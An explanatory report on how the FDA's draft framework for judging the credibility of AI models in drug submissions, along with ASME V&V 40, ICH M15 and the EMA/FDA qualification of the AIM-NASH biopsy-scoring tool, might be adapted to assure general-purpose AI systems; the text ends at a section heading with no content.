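# Using the medicines regulators' model credibility framework to assure general-purpose AI

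## What medicines regulators mean by a credible model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. In January 2025 it proposed a method for judging whether the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is trustworthy enough to count as evidence about a medicine. Under the proposal, a company needs more proof when it relies on the model alone than when it also has other evidence, and more when a mistake would be dangerous than when it would be minor. Companies and public bodies that want to rely on general-purpose AI systems, such as the large language models behind chat assistants, have a similar problem, because they must convince customers, supervisors and themselves that the system is fit for the work. The FDA's method is a natural one to borrow, but it comes from a field where a model mostly does one job described in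 advance, and it is not obvious how much of the method would apply to general-purpose AI.

### Why AI output ends up in a drug submission

A drug submission is the file that a company sends to a regulator when it needs permission to do something with a medicine, for instance to start trials in people or to put the product on the market. It holds the results of laboratory and animal studies and of trials in patients, and an account of how the factory makes and checks the product. The FDA's word for the company is "sponsor". The regulator weighs the file as a whole. The grounds for authorising a drug, according to EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), are demonstrated quality, efficacy and safety, with benefits that outweigh the risks. (The EMA, or European Medicines Agency, is the FDA's counterpart in the European Union.)

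AI changes where some of the numbers in the file come from, but those grounds stay the same. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the draft guidance that sets out the method, includes several typical uses. A sponsor might use a model to predict how a compound behaves in the body, and so run fewer animal studies. It might also use one to combine patient registries, genetic databases and earlier trials to describe how a disease progresses, or to turn raw data from wearable sensors into a measure of whether a treatment worked. Other models sort through reports of side effects once the drug is on sale, or help engineers choose manufacturing conditions.

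The practice is well established, although the published counts differ. In a Federal Register notice of 7 January 2025, the FDA said it had reviewed over 300 submissions with AI and machine learning components. *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a web page of the agency's drug centre, reports experience with over 500 submissions from 2016 to 2023. The larger count covers a period that ended before the notice, so the two figures can hardly measure the same thing. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that Tala Fakhouri, who worked on data science and policy at the drug centre before moving to Parexel, has spoken of more than 800 submissions since 2016, most of them in oncology. The centre describes the recent increase as significant.

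The draft guidance covers only the part of this activity in which a model produces information or data that will support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. This can happen in laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing, or monitoring after the drug is on sale. "Regulatory decision" here includes both the FDA's own rulings and what companies do to comply with FDA rules, such as checking a batch before it leaves the factory.

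The FDA's guidance does not cover drug discovery, the search for promising compounds. This is probably because a compound still has to pass through laboratory, animal and human studies however it was found, so a bad suggestion will usually lose the company money before it can harm a patient. The guidance also excludes "operational efficiencies", such as internal workflows, resource allocation and drafting the submission, provided the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. It therefore doesn't cover using a chat assistant to tidy the prose of a submission, but it presumably does cover using one to fill in a missing result.

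A use outside the guidance is still subject to the law. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) warns that if a company sends the FDA false data from an AI model without independently verifying it, this may amount to a material misrepresentation, whatever the company intended. Other FDA documents cover models that are themselves medical devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes a competency-based approach that the agency has floated for devices with generative AI.

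General-purpose language models are best suited to the drafting and office work that the FDA excludes. The method can still apply to them, because the FDA endorses no particular technique. It would clearly cover a language model that reads side-effect reports and selects which ones go forward, but only as a tool for that one job.

### Credibility, question of interest and context of use

The FDA gives several reasons for treating AI output with care. Training data vary in quality, size and representativeness, which can bias the results. Outsiders, and sometimes the developers, may find it hard to see how a complex model reaches a conclusion. The accuracy of a model's output after deployment is hard to quantify. Performance can also change when new inputs differ from the training data (data drift). A reviewer would struggle to assess most of these problems from the software alone, without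 knowing what inputs it will receive and how people will use its output.

This helps to explain why the FDA defines credibility as trust, established by evidence the sponsor collects, in a model's performance for a particular context of use. Any evidence that supports the model's output for that use may count, but reputation and good performance on other tasks do not. A model can therefore be credible only for particular uses, and a sponsor who wants to apply it to a new one has to make the argument for that use too.

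Two further terms define the model's job. The *question of interest* is the specific question, decision or concern that the model helps to address. The *context of use* is the model's specific role and scope in addressing it.

The FDA illustrates them with an invented medicine, Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant was observed as an inpatient for 24 hours after the dose. Those trials showed that some participants were at low risk, and the sponsor now wants to monitor such people as outpatients. The question of interest is which participants are at low enough risk to go home. To answer it, the sponsor proposes a model whose role is to sort people into a low-risk and a high-risk group, using their baseline characteristics and laboratory values. The model's scope is total, because its output alone would determine who stays and who goes home.

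Now suppose that a physician reviewed every case and could keep anyone in. The question of interest and the software would be the same, but the context of use would be different, and the FDA could reasonably ask for different evidence. This is why the agency wants the sponsor to describe more than the model's inputs and outputs, and to state whether other information, such as animal or clinical studies, will be used alongside the model to answer the question.

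The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Develop a plan to establish the credibility of the model's output in that context.
5. Execute the plan.
6. Document the results and discuss any deviations from the plan.
7. Determine whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Model risk, in step 3, combines how much the model's output counts in the decision with how serious the harm from a wrong decision would be. The FDA took this idea from an engineering standard for simulations of medical devices. Sponsors can't rate the risk until they have settled the question and the context. The rating governs how demanding the plan in step 4 has to be, and the FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss both the rating and the plan with the agency early.

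### The standing of the guidance

FDA guidance documents describe the agency's current thinking and generally do not create legal duties. The word "should" in them indicates a recommendation, and a sponsor may take another approach if it satisfies the applicable statutes and regulations. Still, most sponsors will probably pay attention to guidance, because it describes the thinking of the people who will review their submissions.

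This guidance is also a draft. The FDA asked for comments by 7 April 2025 so it could consider them before starting work on a final version. In June 2026 its web page on the FDA site still carried the words "Draft Level 1 Guidance" and "Not for implementation". A timeline in Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* also lists it as awaiting finalisation.

Leadership changes at the FDA may slow progress on this document. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had both left, raising questions about the agency's overall AI plans. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that AI remained a top priority. In November 2026 Crowell & Moring were still advising companies to prepare for "evolving frameworks and guidance" from the FDA. That phrase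 is too general to show whether this document is final, so at the end of 2026 it is safer to treat it as a draft unless the FDA's own page shows otherwise. A revised version may use different terminology, because US agencies have been writing "Super Intelligence" for AI under an executive order of September 2026, and the FDA (2026) will make that change to older documents as it revises them. This report continues to use "AI".

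On 14 January 2026 the FDA and the EMA released ten joint principles for using AI to generate evidence about medicines. Two of them restate the core of the method in the FDA's draft: a model needs a well-defined context of use, and validation and oversight should be proportionate to that context and to the model risk. A third is that tests should cover the complete system, including how people and the AI interact, and not just the model's output. The other seven cover human-centric design, adherence to standards, multidisciplinary expertise, data governance, sound model development, monitoring over the life cycle, and plain-language information for users and patients.

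The principles are short and carry little legal weight. The EMA text presents all ten as a foundation on which regulators and standards bodies can develop good practice. McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, a law firm's note, describes them as "not formal industry guidance", though informative about where both regulators are heading. The wording of the principles does not support Crowell & Moring's reading that two of them make traceable, fit-for-use data a mandatory prerequisite. The principles matter here because both regulators now start from the context of use.

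### The difficulty with general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI is a model or system that can do many different tasks and whose users decide what to use it for. The company that develops it is the *provider*. An organisation that uses it for a particular purpose is a *deployer*.

Suppose a bank licenses one such model and uses it in four ways. The model drafts replies to customers, which staff edit before sending. It ranks fraud alerts so that staff know which to open first. It freezes accounts that look compromised, and nobody reviews the freeze. It also talks to customers directly, as an open chat assistant on the bank's website.

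The bank needs *assurance*, which means giving others justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe or reliable. One established form is the *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A credibility assessment is somewhat similar, because the sponsor also argues from evidence to a claim about one stated setting. However, the FDA's sponsor claims that a model performs well enough to inform a particular decision, whereas the author of a safety case must address the harm a system might do, including harm unrelated to its accuracy at the assigned task.

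When the FDA decides whether to authorise a medicine, it is judging the drug, and the model's output is one part of the application. Reviewers can question that output, compare it with the other evidence or ask for more. Answers from the bank's chat assistant reach the customer without any such review.

Three of the bank's uses fit the FDA's terms fairly well. For fraud alerts, the question of interest could be "Which alerts should staff open first?", and the bank can describe what the model does with an alert and what staff do with the ranking. The chat assistant is harder to fit to these terms because customers will ask it about lost cards, but some will also ask about a tax bill, a divorce settlement, an investment offer from a stranger or a way round the bank's own security checks. The bank could enter "answers customers' questions" as the context of use, but an assessor could not tell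 from that which decisions customers will base on the answers, or how much harm a wrong answer would do. The model's provider would find it even harder to define the context of use, because it may have many deployers and see little of what any of them does with the model.

The FDA's method works out risk from the use, and the required evidence from the risk. Without a defined use, neither can be worked out. Nobody can list all the uses of general-purpose AI, so it is unclear whether anyone can scale the evidence to the risk.

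## How influence and consequence set the evidence required

The FDA's seven steps take a company from a description of a model's job to a body of evidence. The FDA works through the first three steps with two hypothetical products: Drug A, whose sponsor wants to use a model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose, and Drug B, an injectable medicine. It takes neither example past step 3 because the right evidence depends on the details of a real development programme. The draft therefore shows how to rate a model's risk but gives no worked example of the evidence a given rating calls for.

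### From the question to a risk rating (steps 1 to 3)

Drug B comes in multi-dose vials. If a vial holds the wrong amount, staff may be unable to draw out the labelled quantity, or may combine vials to make up one dose, and either could lead to a medication error. The manufacturer proposes a camera system with an AI model that checks the fill level of every vial. For step 1, the question of interest is "Do vials of Drug B meet established fill volume specifications?"

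In step 2 the manufacturer describes the context of use. The model's role is to analyse images of the vials and detect deviations in volume. Its scope is narrower than that of Drug A's model, because staff also measure the volume in a representative sample of vials from each batch before release. That testing will affect the rating in step 3.

In Step 3, the sponsor makes two independent ratings: *model influence* (how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence) and *decision consequence* (how serious the harm from a wrong decision would be). The FDA recommends considering both the severity and probability of the harm when rating consequence. This rating depends only on the question, so it would be the same if the sponsor answered the question without the model.

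The FDA combines the two ratings in a matrix, where model risk rises as either rating rises. *Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan* (Santiago, Butakoff and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to a simulated heart pump and scores each combination from 1 to 5. The grid below uses those scores and shows where the FDA's ratings place the two drugs.

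| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 3 | 4 | 5 (Drug A) |
| Medium influence | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low influence | 1 | 2 | 3 (Drug B) |

Drug A's model has high influence because it is the only evidence used to decide which participants stay in. The consequence is high too, since a participant wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction without proper treatment. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high. For Drug B the consequence is also high, because the wrong volume would seriously affect product quality. But the sampling before release makes the model's influence low, so the FDA rates the overall risk as medium. If the manufacturer dropped the sampling, the model would be the only evidence, and its risk would presumably be as high as that of Drug A's model.

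Extra evidence can move a model down the grid, from high influence to low, but not to the left, because the harm from a wrong answer stays the same. A model that helps with a high-consequence decision therefore always carries at least medium risk on this grid.

The rating for Drug B is more debatable than the FDA's short account suggests. The model checks every vial, while staff measure only a sample. As an invented example, suppose a batch of 10,000 vials contains 10 underfilled ones, the model misses all 10, and staff measure 20 vials. The chance that staff find any of the underfilled ones is about 2%. Sampling is good at detecting a fault that affects the whole batch, such as a badly set filling machine, but poor at detecting scattered bad vials, for which the model is close to being the only check. Whether the model's influence is really low depends on which kind of fault the manufacturer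 is worried about, and that isn't stated in the question of interest.

A model's accuracy does not affect its risk rating. The FDA defines model risk as the possibility that the output leads to a wrong decision and then to harm, and distinguishes this from any risk intrinsic to the model. Two models with the same job therefore get the same rating even if only one is accurate, and the sponsor then has to show whether its model is accurate.

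### Planning and collecting the evidence (steps 4 to 6)

In step 4, the sponsor writes a credibility assessment plan. The FDA suggests contents for the plan under four headings and accepts that some items will not apply to every model.

| Part of the plan | What the sponsor describes |
|---|---|
| Model | Its inputs, outputs, architecture, features and parameters; how the developers selected the features; the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces); why they chose this type of model |
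| Development data | How the developers collected, processed, labelled, stored and divided the data; what they used each dataset for; why the data are relevant and reliable enough for the context of use |
| Training | The learning method; performance measures with confidence intervals; precautions against overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that do not hold elsewhere); settings such as the learning rate; any pre-trained model and the data behind it; any calibration; how the developers controlled software quality and tracked versions |
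| Evaluation | Where the test data came from and how the sponsor kept them independent; how well they match the context of use; how closely predictions agree with observations; performance measures and uncertainty; limitations and possible biases; checks that the code is free of errors |

The evaluation part probably matters most to a reviewer. Test data should be independent of the data used to build the model. The FDA suggests, for example, taking test data from a different clinical trial or health care system. If the two sets overlap, the sponsor has to explain why. Where a person works with the model, the sponsor should evaluate how the two perform together.

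The item on pre-trained models is difficult to answer for general-purpose AI. The FDA asks which dataset the developers used for pre-training and how the sponsor developed or obtained the model. A bank that licensed a general-purpose model could describe its own test cases fully, but it would depend on the provider for information about the pre-training data.

Model risk determines how much of this the sponsor has to supply. The FDA may request minimal information for certain low-risk models, and everything in the table and more for high-risk models. The acceptance criteria, which are the performance levels the model must reach, should also be stricter for high-risk models. The draft gives no figures for these levels, so a numerical target has to come from somewhere else. It also describes only the two ends of the risk scale, so the manufacturer of Drug B, whose model has medium risk, would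 have to ask the agency what medium risk requires.

The sponsor should have at least the question of interest, the context of use, the risk rating and a proposal for the assessment ready for an early discussion with the FDA. It can fill in the details after hearing the FDA's view. After carrying out the plan (step 5), the sponsor describes the results and any deviations from the plan in a credibility assessment report (step 6). The sponsor and the FDA agree whether the report goes into a submission or a meeting package, or stays with the sponsor until the FDA requests it, for instance at an inspection.

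### When the evidence falls short (step 7)

If either the sponsor or the agency concludes that the model is not credible enough for its risk, the FDA lists five possible outcomes:

1. The sponsor adds other types of evidence, which lowers the model's influence.
2. The sponsor makes the assessment more rigorous, or adds development data to improve the output.
3. The sponsor sets up controls to mitigate the risk.
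4. The sponsor changes the modelling approach.
5. The sponsor treats the output as inadequate, and the context of use is rejected or revised.

Suppose the bank tests its automatic account freezes and the results are disappointing. It could have an employee check other records before each freeze takes effect, which would lower the model's influence. It could test the model on more cases, or train it further on examples of compromised accounts. As a control, it could make every freeze expire after an hour unless staff confirm it. It could also replace the general-purpose model with one built for detecting fraud, or give up automatic freezes and let the model only raise alerts.

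Only some of these changes improve the model. Adding an employee's check lowers the requirement the model has to meet, which is reasonable if the employee would catch the model's mistakes. An employee who approves every freeze within two seconds adds almost no protection, even though the bank would describe the context of use in the same way. The bank can find out whether the check works by testing the employee and the model together, as the FDA recommends in step 4. A freeze that expires after an hour does less damage when it is wrong, but the FDA doesn't explain in its draft whether such a control changes the risk rating or only compensates for weak evidence.

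### The engineering standard behind the first three steps

The FDA took the concepts of model risk, question of interest and context of use from *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) usually known as V&V 40. The standard applies to computational models of medical devices, such as a simulation of the stresses in a metal implant. Its central rule is that a model's credibility should match how much people rely on it and the consequences of a wrong decision. The FDA acknowledges in a footnote that ASME developed the standard for physics-based models, and that the AI draft uses only its high-level concepts.

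V&V 40 uses the risk rating to set the evidence required for 13 *credibility factors*, some of which divide into smaller ones. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) sorts these factors into three groups. Verification covers whether the software solves the model's equations correctly and how large the numerical errors are. Validation covers how well the results agree with real-world measurements. Applicability covers how closely the conditions of those measurements resemble the context of use.

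Each factor has a *gradation*, a ladder of activities that become more rigorous from one level to the next. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, a recent application of the standard, puts the number of levels at between two and four. For the number of test samples, the ladder has three:

- (a) one sample
- (b) several samples, but too few to be statistically relevant
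- (c) a statistically relevant number of samples

The user chooses a target level on each ladder based on the model risk, and afterwards records the level the work reached.

Choosing a target level for each factor still takes judgement. Santiago and colleagues rated their heart-pump model at low influence and high consequence, the same cell as Drug B. They aimed for a middle level or higher on most factors, but for the number of test samples they aimed for the lowest level, a single sample. In the rib-plate study, the modellers also used professional judgement to set targets from their risk rating. Readers can disagree with any of these choices, but they can see from the ladder what the modellers chose and what they could have done instead.

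Many topics in the FDA's AI draft overlap with the factors in V&V 40, including code checks, agreement with observed data and the relevance of the test data. But the draft doesn't rank the activities under any topic from weak to strong, as V&V 40 does. A sponsor can learn from it that test data should suit the context of use, but not what would count as a modest or a thorough demonstration of this.

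Part of the reason may be technical. One way to verify a physics simulation is to run it on a problem whose exact solution is known. A model that has learned from data usually has no governing equations to solve, so much of the verification group doesn't apply to it. The ladder for test samples could be adapted easily enough. For a model that reads scans, the levels might be data from one hospital, from several hospitals, and from a sample that represents all the hospitals where doctors will use the model.

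The FDA does use gradations in its final guidance for device models, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which builds on V&V 40. In a webinar of the same title, FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) explained that companies define a gradation for each factor and choose a target level according to the risk. Before testing, companies also explain why the planned evidence would be sufficient if the results came out as expected. The AI draft has no separate step for this, although an early discussion of the plan could serve the same purpose.

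This device guidance, which has ladders, applies to physics-based and other first-principles models, and Pathmanathan lists standalone machine learning among its exclusions. The FDA document that does cover a drug company's AI model has no ladders. ASME may eventually fill this gap. The engineering magazine Machine Design reports that the society is developing further standards in areas including AI and machine learning, and pharmaceutical products.

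### The extra rating in the international guideline

A related guideline, M15, has moved faster than the FDA's AI draft. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical guidelines. M15 covers model-informed drug development, the use of computer models and simulations to generate evidence about a drug. On 29 January 2026, it reached the stage at which regulators can implement it, according to Eglovitch (2026), *ICH adopts M15 guideline on model-informed drug development*. EMA's committee for human medicines gave its final adoption that same month (*ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development*, 2026). The FDA published its version, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), as final guidance in June.

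M15 also adapts concepts from V&V 40, and its list of modelling methods includes AI and machine learning. So a final guideline with the same basic structure already exists for some AI models.

Besides influence, consequence and risk, M15 has a rating called *model impact*. This is how far the company's modelling strategy departs from regulatory standards for answering the question, or from regulators' expectations where no standard exists. Model impact would be high if a company used a simulation in place of a trial that regulators would normally expect, and low if it used the same simulation to choose doses for a trial it was going to run anyway.

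Impact often rises with influence, because a model that replaces a standard study tends to be the main evidence. But if regulators already accept a certain kind of simulation in place of a study, a company could rely on it entirely (high influence) without asking for anything unusual (low impact). Under M15, the model risk determines how thoroughly the company has to evaluate the model, while the impact rating helps with planning and with early agreement between the company and the regulator. A novel proposal does not automatically need more testing, but the company will probably have to explain more. The FDA's AI draft has no impact rating, so a company that follows it records how much the decision depends on the model but not how far the whole approach departs from normal practice.

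The two documents also differ on how to rate risk when one of influence and consequence is low and the other is high. The AI draft rates Drug B's model as medium risk because it has low influence and high consequence. Under M15, the rating in such a case "may be driven by the most influential of the two", and the company explains its reasoning. An assessor who followed M15 could therefore reasonably rate the model as high risk and ask for more evidence about the same camera system.

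Influence and consequence are a sensible pair of factors for rating risk, but others working from the same starting point have chosen different ones. *A risk and credibility framework for in silico clinical trials*, which concerns simulated trials of medical devices, bases the risk rating on scope, coverage and severity.

### How far to trust the grid

The FDA's AI draft doesn't define the boundaries between low, medium and high, so the sponsor has to judge where they fall when filling in the grid. M15 gives a little guidance on influence, which should generally be rated high when the model is the only support for a decision. For consequence, Pathmanathan gives two reference points from medical devices, with inconvenience to the patient at the low end and serious injury or death at the high end. Most difficult cases will fall between them. The sponsor also has to combine severity and probability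 into one consequence rating, and decide how much the other evidence reduces the model's influence.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) raises an older and more general objection to grids of this kind. It found that typical tables for converting ratings of frequency and severity into priority levels can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different size, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. This undermines the belief, described in Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), that the ranking from a matrix reflects an underlying numerical ranking.

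The objection to Cox's tables also applies to the FDA's grid, although the grid uses influence instead of frequency. Influence works roughly like a probability, because the more a decision depends on a model, the more likely a model error is to cause a wrong decision. The consequence rating is even closer to what Cox studied, because it combines severity with probability.

An invented example shows both problems. Suppose a drug maker has four models. For each one, it can measure the share of the model's errors that lead to a wrong decision and the cost of a wrong decision. It rates influence as low if the share is below 10% and high if it is above 50%. It rates consequence as low if the cost is below $1,000 and high if it is above $10,000. The scores come from the 1-to-5 grid above, and the last column is the share multiplied by the cost.

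| Model | Errors that lead to a wrong decision | Cost of a wrong decision | Score | Expected cost per model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% (medium) | $9,000 (medium) | 3 | $4,050 |
| 2 | 12% (medium) | $11,000 (high) | 4 | $1,320 |
| 3 | 60% (high) | $11,000 (high) | 5 | $6,600 |
| 4 | 100% (high) | $1,000,000 (high) | 5 | $1,000,000 |

Model 2 scores higher than Model 1, although an error by Model 1 costs about three times as much on average. Models 3 and 4 have the same score, although an error by Model 4 costs about 150 times as much. Finer categories would make these scoring mistakes smaller, but two nearly identical models could still fall on opposite sides of any boundary the company draws.

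A later review of 30 papers that recommended risk matrices as best practice found further flaws in the matrices, according to a summary from SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers. One is that rankings can be arbitrary, because there is no standard for how to use the scores. This is a reason to be careful with a scale of 1 to 5, which looks more precise than "low", "medium" and "high" but contains no more information.

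Defenders of matrices mostly accept the arithmetic but argue that matrices are useful for more than the rating. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, writes that they encourage robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating, and bring some consistency to how people set priorities. He also objects to reading Cox as a call to abandon matrices, and quotes with approval Cox's conclusion that they "should be used with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments." Another common defence is that a matrix works when there is little or no data. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) acknowledges that people value matrices for this, but concludes that they have many flaws. The defence is relevant here because a company with a new use for an AI model will rarely have figures like those in the table.

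Wrong rankings from the grid do the most damage when an organisation uses it to compare many risks and divide a fixed budget among them, as a company with fifty AI tools and one testing team would. The FDA usually looks at one model for one purpose, and it discusses the rating with the sponsor before the work begins, so there is a chance to notice an absurd rating.

The more serious problem with the FDA's method is that it has no rating above "high." A model whose error could kill one trial participant and a model whose error could harm thousands of patients may both rate as high influence and high consequence. The agency can ask for more information about either, but the sponsor of the more dangerous model cannot tell from the rating that it should expect to need much stronger evidence.

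M15 comes closer than the AI draft to meeting Cox's condition. Under M15, a sponsor has to justify every rating of low, medium or high in writing, so a reviewer can challenge the reasoning as well as the result. The AI draft's account of step 3 calls for expertise and judgement but doesn't require written justifications. A sponsor could still add them, and could report any figures it has for error rates and harm next to the rating.

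## How the method has worked in medicines

Engineers have applied the risk rating from ASME's standard to simulations of implants, and FDA staff have proposed applying it to simulations of drugs in the body. The EMA and the FDA have also accepted an AI tool that scores liver biopsies, after extensive tests for one fixed use. People can evidently carry out the main steps on real products, but it is much less clear that the steps lead to better decisions.

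### Simulations of implants and drugs

*Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep* concerns a simulation of how an artificial knee wears down. The researchers scored their evidence on each credibility factor, using V&V 40 and the FDA's guidance for device models. They concluded that the simulation was credible for uses of low to medium risk, provided that the simulation and the physical tests both ran in one particular mode. A manufacturer could therefore use the simulation alongside other evidence, but could not cite this result to justify using it as the only evidence that a new implant was safe.

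The researchers also had to convert V&V 40's two to four levels into the FDA scheme's five, so they adapted the target for each factor separately. A different conversion could presumably have moved some factors from just above the target to just below it.

The FDA has also considered using the standard for physiologically based pharmacokinetic models, which simulate how a drug moves through the body. Colleen Kuemmel of the FDA presented a white paper on this at a workshop, according to *Development of best practices in physiologically based pharmacokinetic modeling*. Her version had five steps and was meant to standardise terms and how such models are evaluated. The white paper described a "potential application", so it is better evidence that the vocabulary carries over from devices to drugs than that the method improves drug decisions.

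*Credibility Assessment of the Patient-Specific Modeling of the Aneurysmal Ascending Thoracic Aorta* applies the method to a model of an individual patient's enlarged aorta. Physicians could use such models to plan treatment.

All these models start from known physics or physiology. The liver-biopsy tool learned from examples instead, and its review describes in detail the evidence that regulators have accepted for such a model.

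### An AI tool that scores liver biopsies

MASH (formerly called NASH) is a severe liver disease in which a build-up of fat causes inflammation and scarring. In trials of MASH drugs, pathologists examine biopsies and score four features: fat, inflammation, swollen cells (ballooning) and scarring. Trials use the scores to help decide which patients can join and whether the drug worked. Pathologists often disagree about the scores, so trials commonly have several of them read each biopsy.

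PathAI built AIM-NASH, a tool that scores scanned images of the biopsies. In February 2025 the EMA's committee for human medicines adopted a favourable opinion on it, the EMA's first on an AI-based method. FDA (2025) announced in December that it had also qualified the tool, the first AI tool it had qualified for drug development. Qualification means the regulator accepts a tool for a stated use, so drug companies can use it in their trials without each validating it from the beginning. PathAI (2025) now calls the product AIM-MASH AI Assist.

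EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) sets out the agreed context of use. The tool helps a single central pathologist select patients and measure results in phase 2 and phase 3 trials of MASH drugs. The pathologist checks that the sample is usable, looks for other findings, and accepts or rejects each score. The slides should be scanned on one model of scanner, the Aperio AT2. The scanner and the duty to accept or reject each score were not in PathAI's original proposal and were added during the review.

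For the main validation study, PathAI collected 1,501 cases from three drug trials. Two expert pathologists scored each case, a third settled any disagreements, and the result became the reference score. Eight other pathologists scored cases without the tool, and six scored them with it.

PathAI measured agreement with the reference using weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. To meet the acceptance criterion, pathologists using the tool had to score no more than 0.1 below pathologists working without it, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. Those using the tool met the criterion on all four features.

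| Feature | Pathologists without the tool | Pathologists with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Scarring | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

The tool helped with assessing inflammation and ballooning, on which experts disagree most, but made almost no difference to assessing fat and scarring. Agreement on inflammation in PathAI's study was low, at 0.42, but close to the 0.46 that two panels of experts reached with each other in an earlier study that the EMA considered. On fat, the same panels reached 0.83, well above the 0.68 in PathAI's study. These comparisons are rough because the two studies used different biopsies and methods.

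### What the pathologist can change

The workflow in the EMA's opinion gives pathologists less freedom than the FDA's description of them as "fully responsible for final interpretation" suggests. A pathologist whose score would differ from the tool's by one point still accepts the tool's score. Only a difference of two points sends the case to a second pathologist. Ballooning has just three grades, from 0 to 2, so a pathologist can dispute that score only when the tool gives 0 and the pathologist would give 2, or the reverse.

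In a phase 3 trial of the drug resmetirom, treatment counted as a success for a patient if scarring improved by one stage and the other features did not worsen. An error of one stage could therefore cause a failure to be recorded as a success without triggering a second opinion.

In the validation study, one-point disagreements occurred in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and two-point disagreements in fewer than 2%. This helps explain why the last two columns of the table are so similar. Adding a pathologist changed the agreement by 0.017 on scarring and by 0.003 or less on every other feature.

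PathAI adopted the two-point rule because much of the inconsistency that the tool removes would return if every pathologist could move every score by a point. Pathologists also reject poor samples and notice other diseases, and the kappa figures do not measure the value of that work. Even so, the tool influences the scores far more than the word "aid" implies. The EMA recognised part of this problem and advised drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect changes when they use human scores for the rejected slides instead of the tool's.

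The bank could make the same mistake with its drafted replies if it told staff to send each draft unchanged unless they found a serious error. Staff would still review every reply, but smaller errors would reach customers. The bank could measure what the review achieves by comparing a sample of drafts with the replies sent and counting the errors staff had removed.

### The criteria that the tool missed

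AIM-NASH did not pass every test. It can mark the features it finds with coloured overlays, and PathAI wanted to show that the overlays captured each feature at least 85% of the time. For ballooning the measured rate was 87%, but the confidence interval extended down to 83%, so the result missed the criterion. The EMA wrote that the study could not formally count as successful, but it accepted the result, partly because experts disagree about ballooning and partly because a pathologist also reads the slide.

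PathAI also had the same slides scanned at three sites, aiming to show that the tool's scores would agree more than 85% of the time. It showed this only for ballooning. Agreement on the other three features was between 84.7% and 86.8%, too close to 85% to show that the tool had met the target. PathAI argued that differences between laboratories may have contributed, and that in a real trial the pathologist could ask for a new stain or scan.

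The tool also fell short in separating patients with little or no scarring from other patients. Its results were outside the 0.1 margin once PathAI allowed for uncertainty. This was a secondary measure, and the data were limited, as fewer than 1% of the cases had no scarring at all. PathAI had not documented its acceptance criteria before an earlier internal test, though it reported that the results met its usual standard.

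A regulator can reasonably accept some missed criteria when it explains why, and the EMA's reasons are open to inspection. But several of those reasons rely on the pathologist as a safeguard. This works less well for doubtful scores than for faded slides, because a pathologist can see and reject a faded slide but has to leave a score in place when they disagree with it by one point.

The EMA also considered what happened when researchers applied the tool to five completed trials. In a trial of pegbelfermin, the difference between drug and placebo was statistically significant with the tool's scores but not with the pathologists' scores. In a trial of semaglutide, the lower doses looked less effective with the tool's scores. The EMA was reassured that the changes went in both directions, which gave no sign of systematic bias. The comparison cannot show which scores were right. The researchers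 also used the tool without a pathologist, which is outside the context of use the EMA approved.

### Consistency and later outcomes

The EMA and the FDA both accepted AIM-NASH, but this is weak evidence that assessors can agree, because it concerns one tool and the FDA decided about nine months after the EMA. It is not evidence that they would agree on risk ratings, because the EMA's opinion does not rate model influence or decision consequence. PathAI had also discussed its plans with the EMA in 2021, long before the FDA published its draft. AIM-NASH is therefore a good example of matching evidence to a context of use, but not of using a risk rating to decide how much evidence to collect.

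Two competent assessors could easily rate this tool differently. One who read that it was "an aid to a single central pathologist" might rate its influence as medium, while another who had studied the two-point rule might rate it as high. Two teams could rate the same twenty models without conferring, then measure their agreement with weighted kappa, the statistic PathAI used for pathologists. The bank could try this on a small scale by asking two teams to rate its four uses separately. Four uses are too few for a reliable statistic, but any disagreement would show which descriptions were unclear.

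Finding out whether the method prevents wrong decisions would take longer. Researchers would have to follow decisions that relied on approved models, count how many turned out to be wrong, and compare them with similar decisions made another way. For AIM-NASH, they would check whether drugs that looked effective on the tool's scores later protected patients from cirrhosis, liver failure and death. Neither the EMA's opinion nor the FDA's announcement reports such outcomes. Both regulators qualified the tool in 2025, and the resmetirom trial took its main biopsy measurements only after 52 weeks of treatment, so useful results are probably years away.

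### Objections to the FDA's draft

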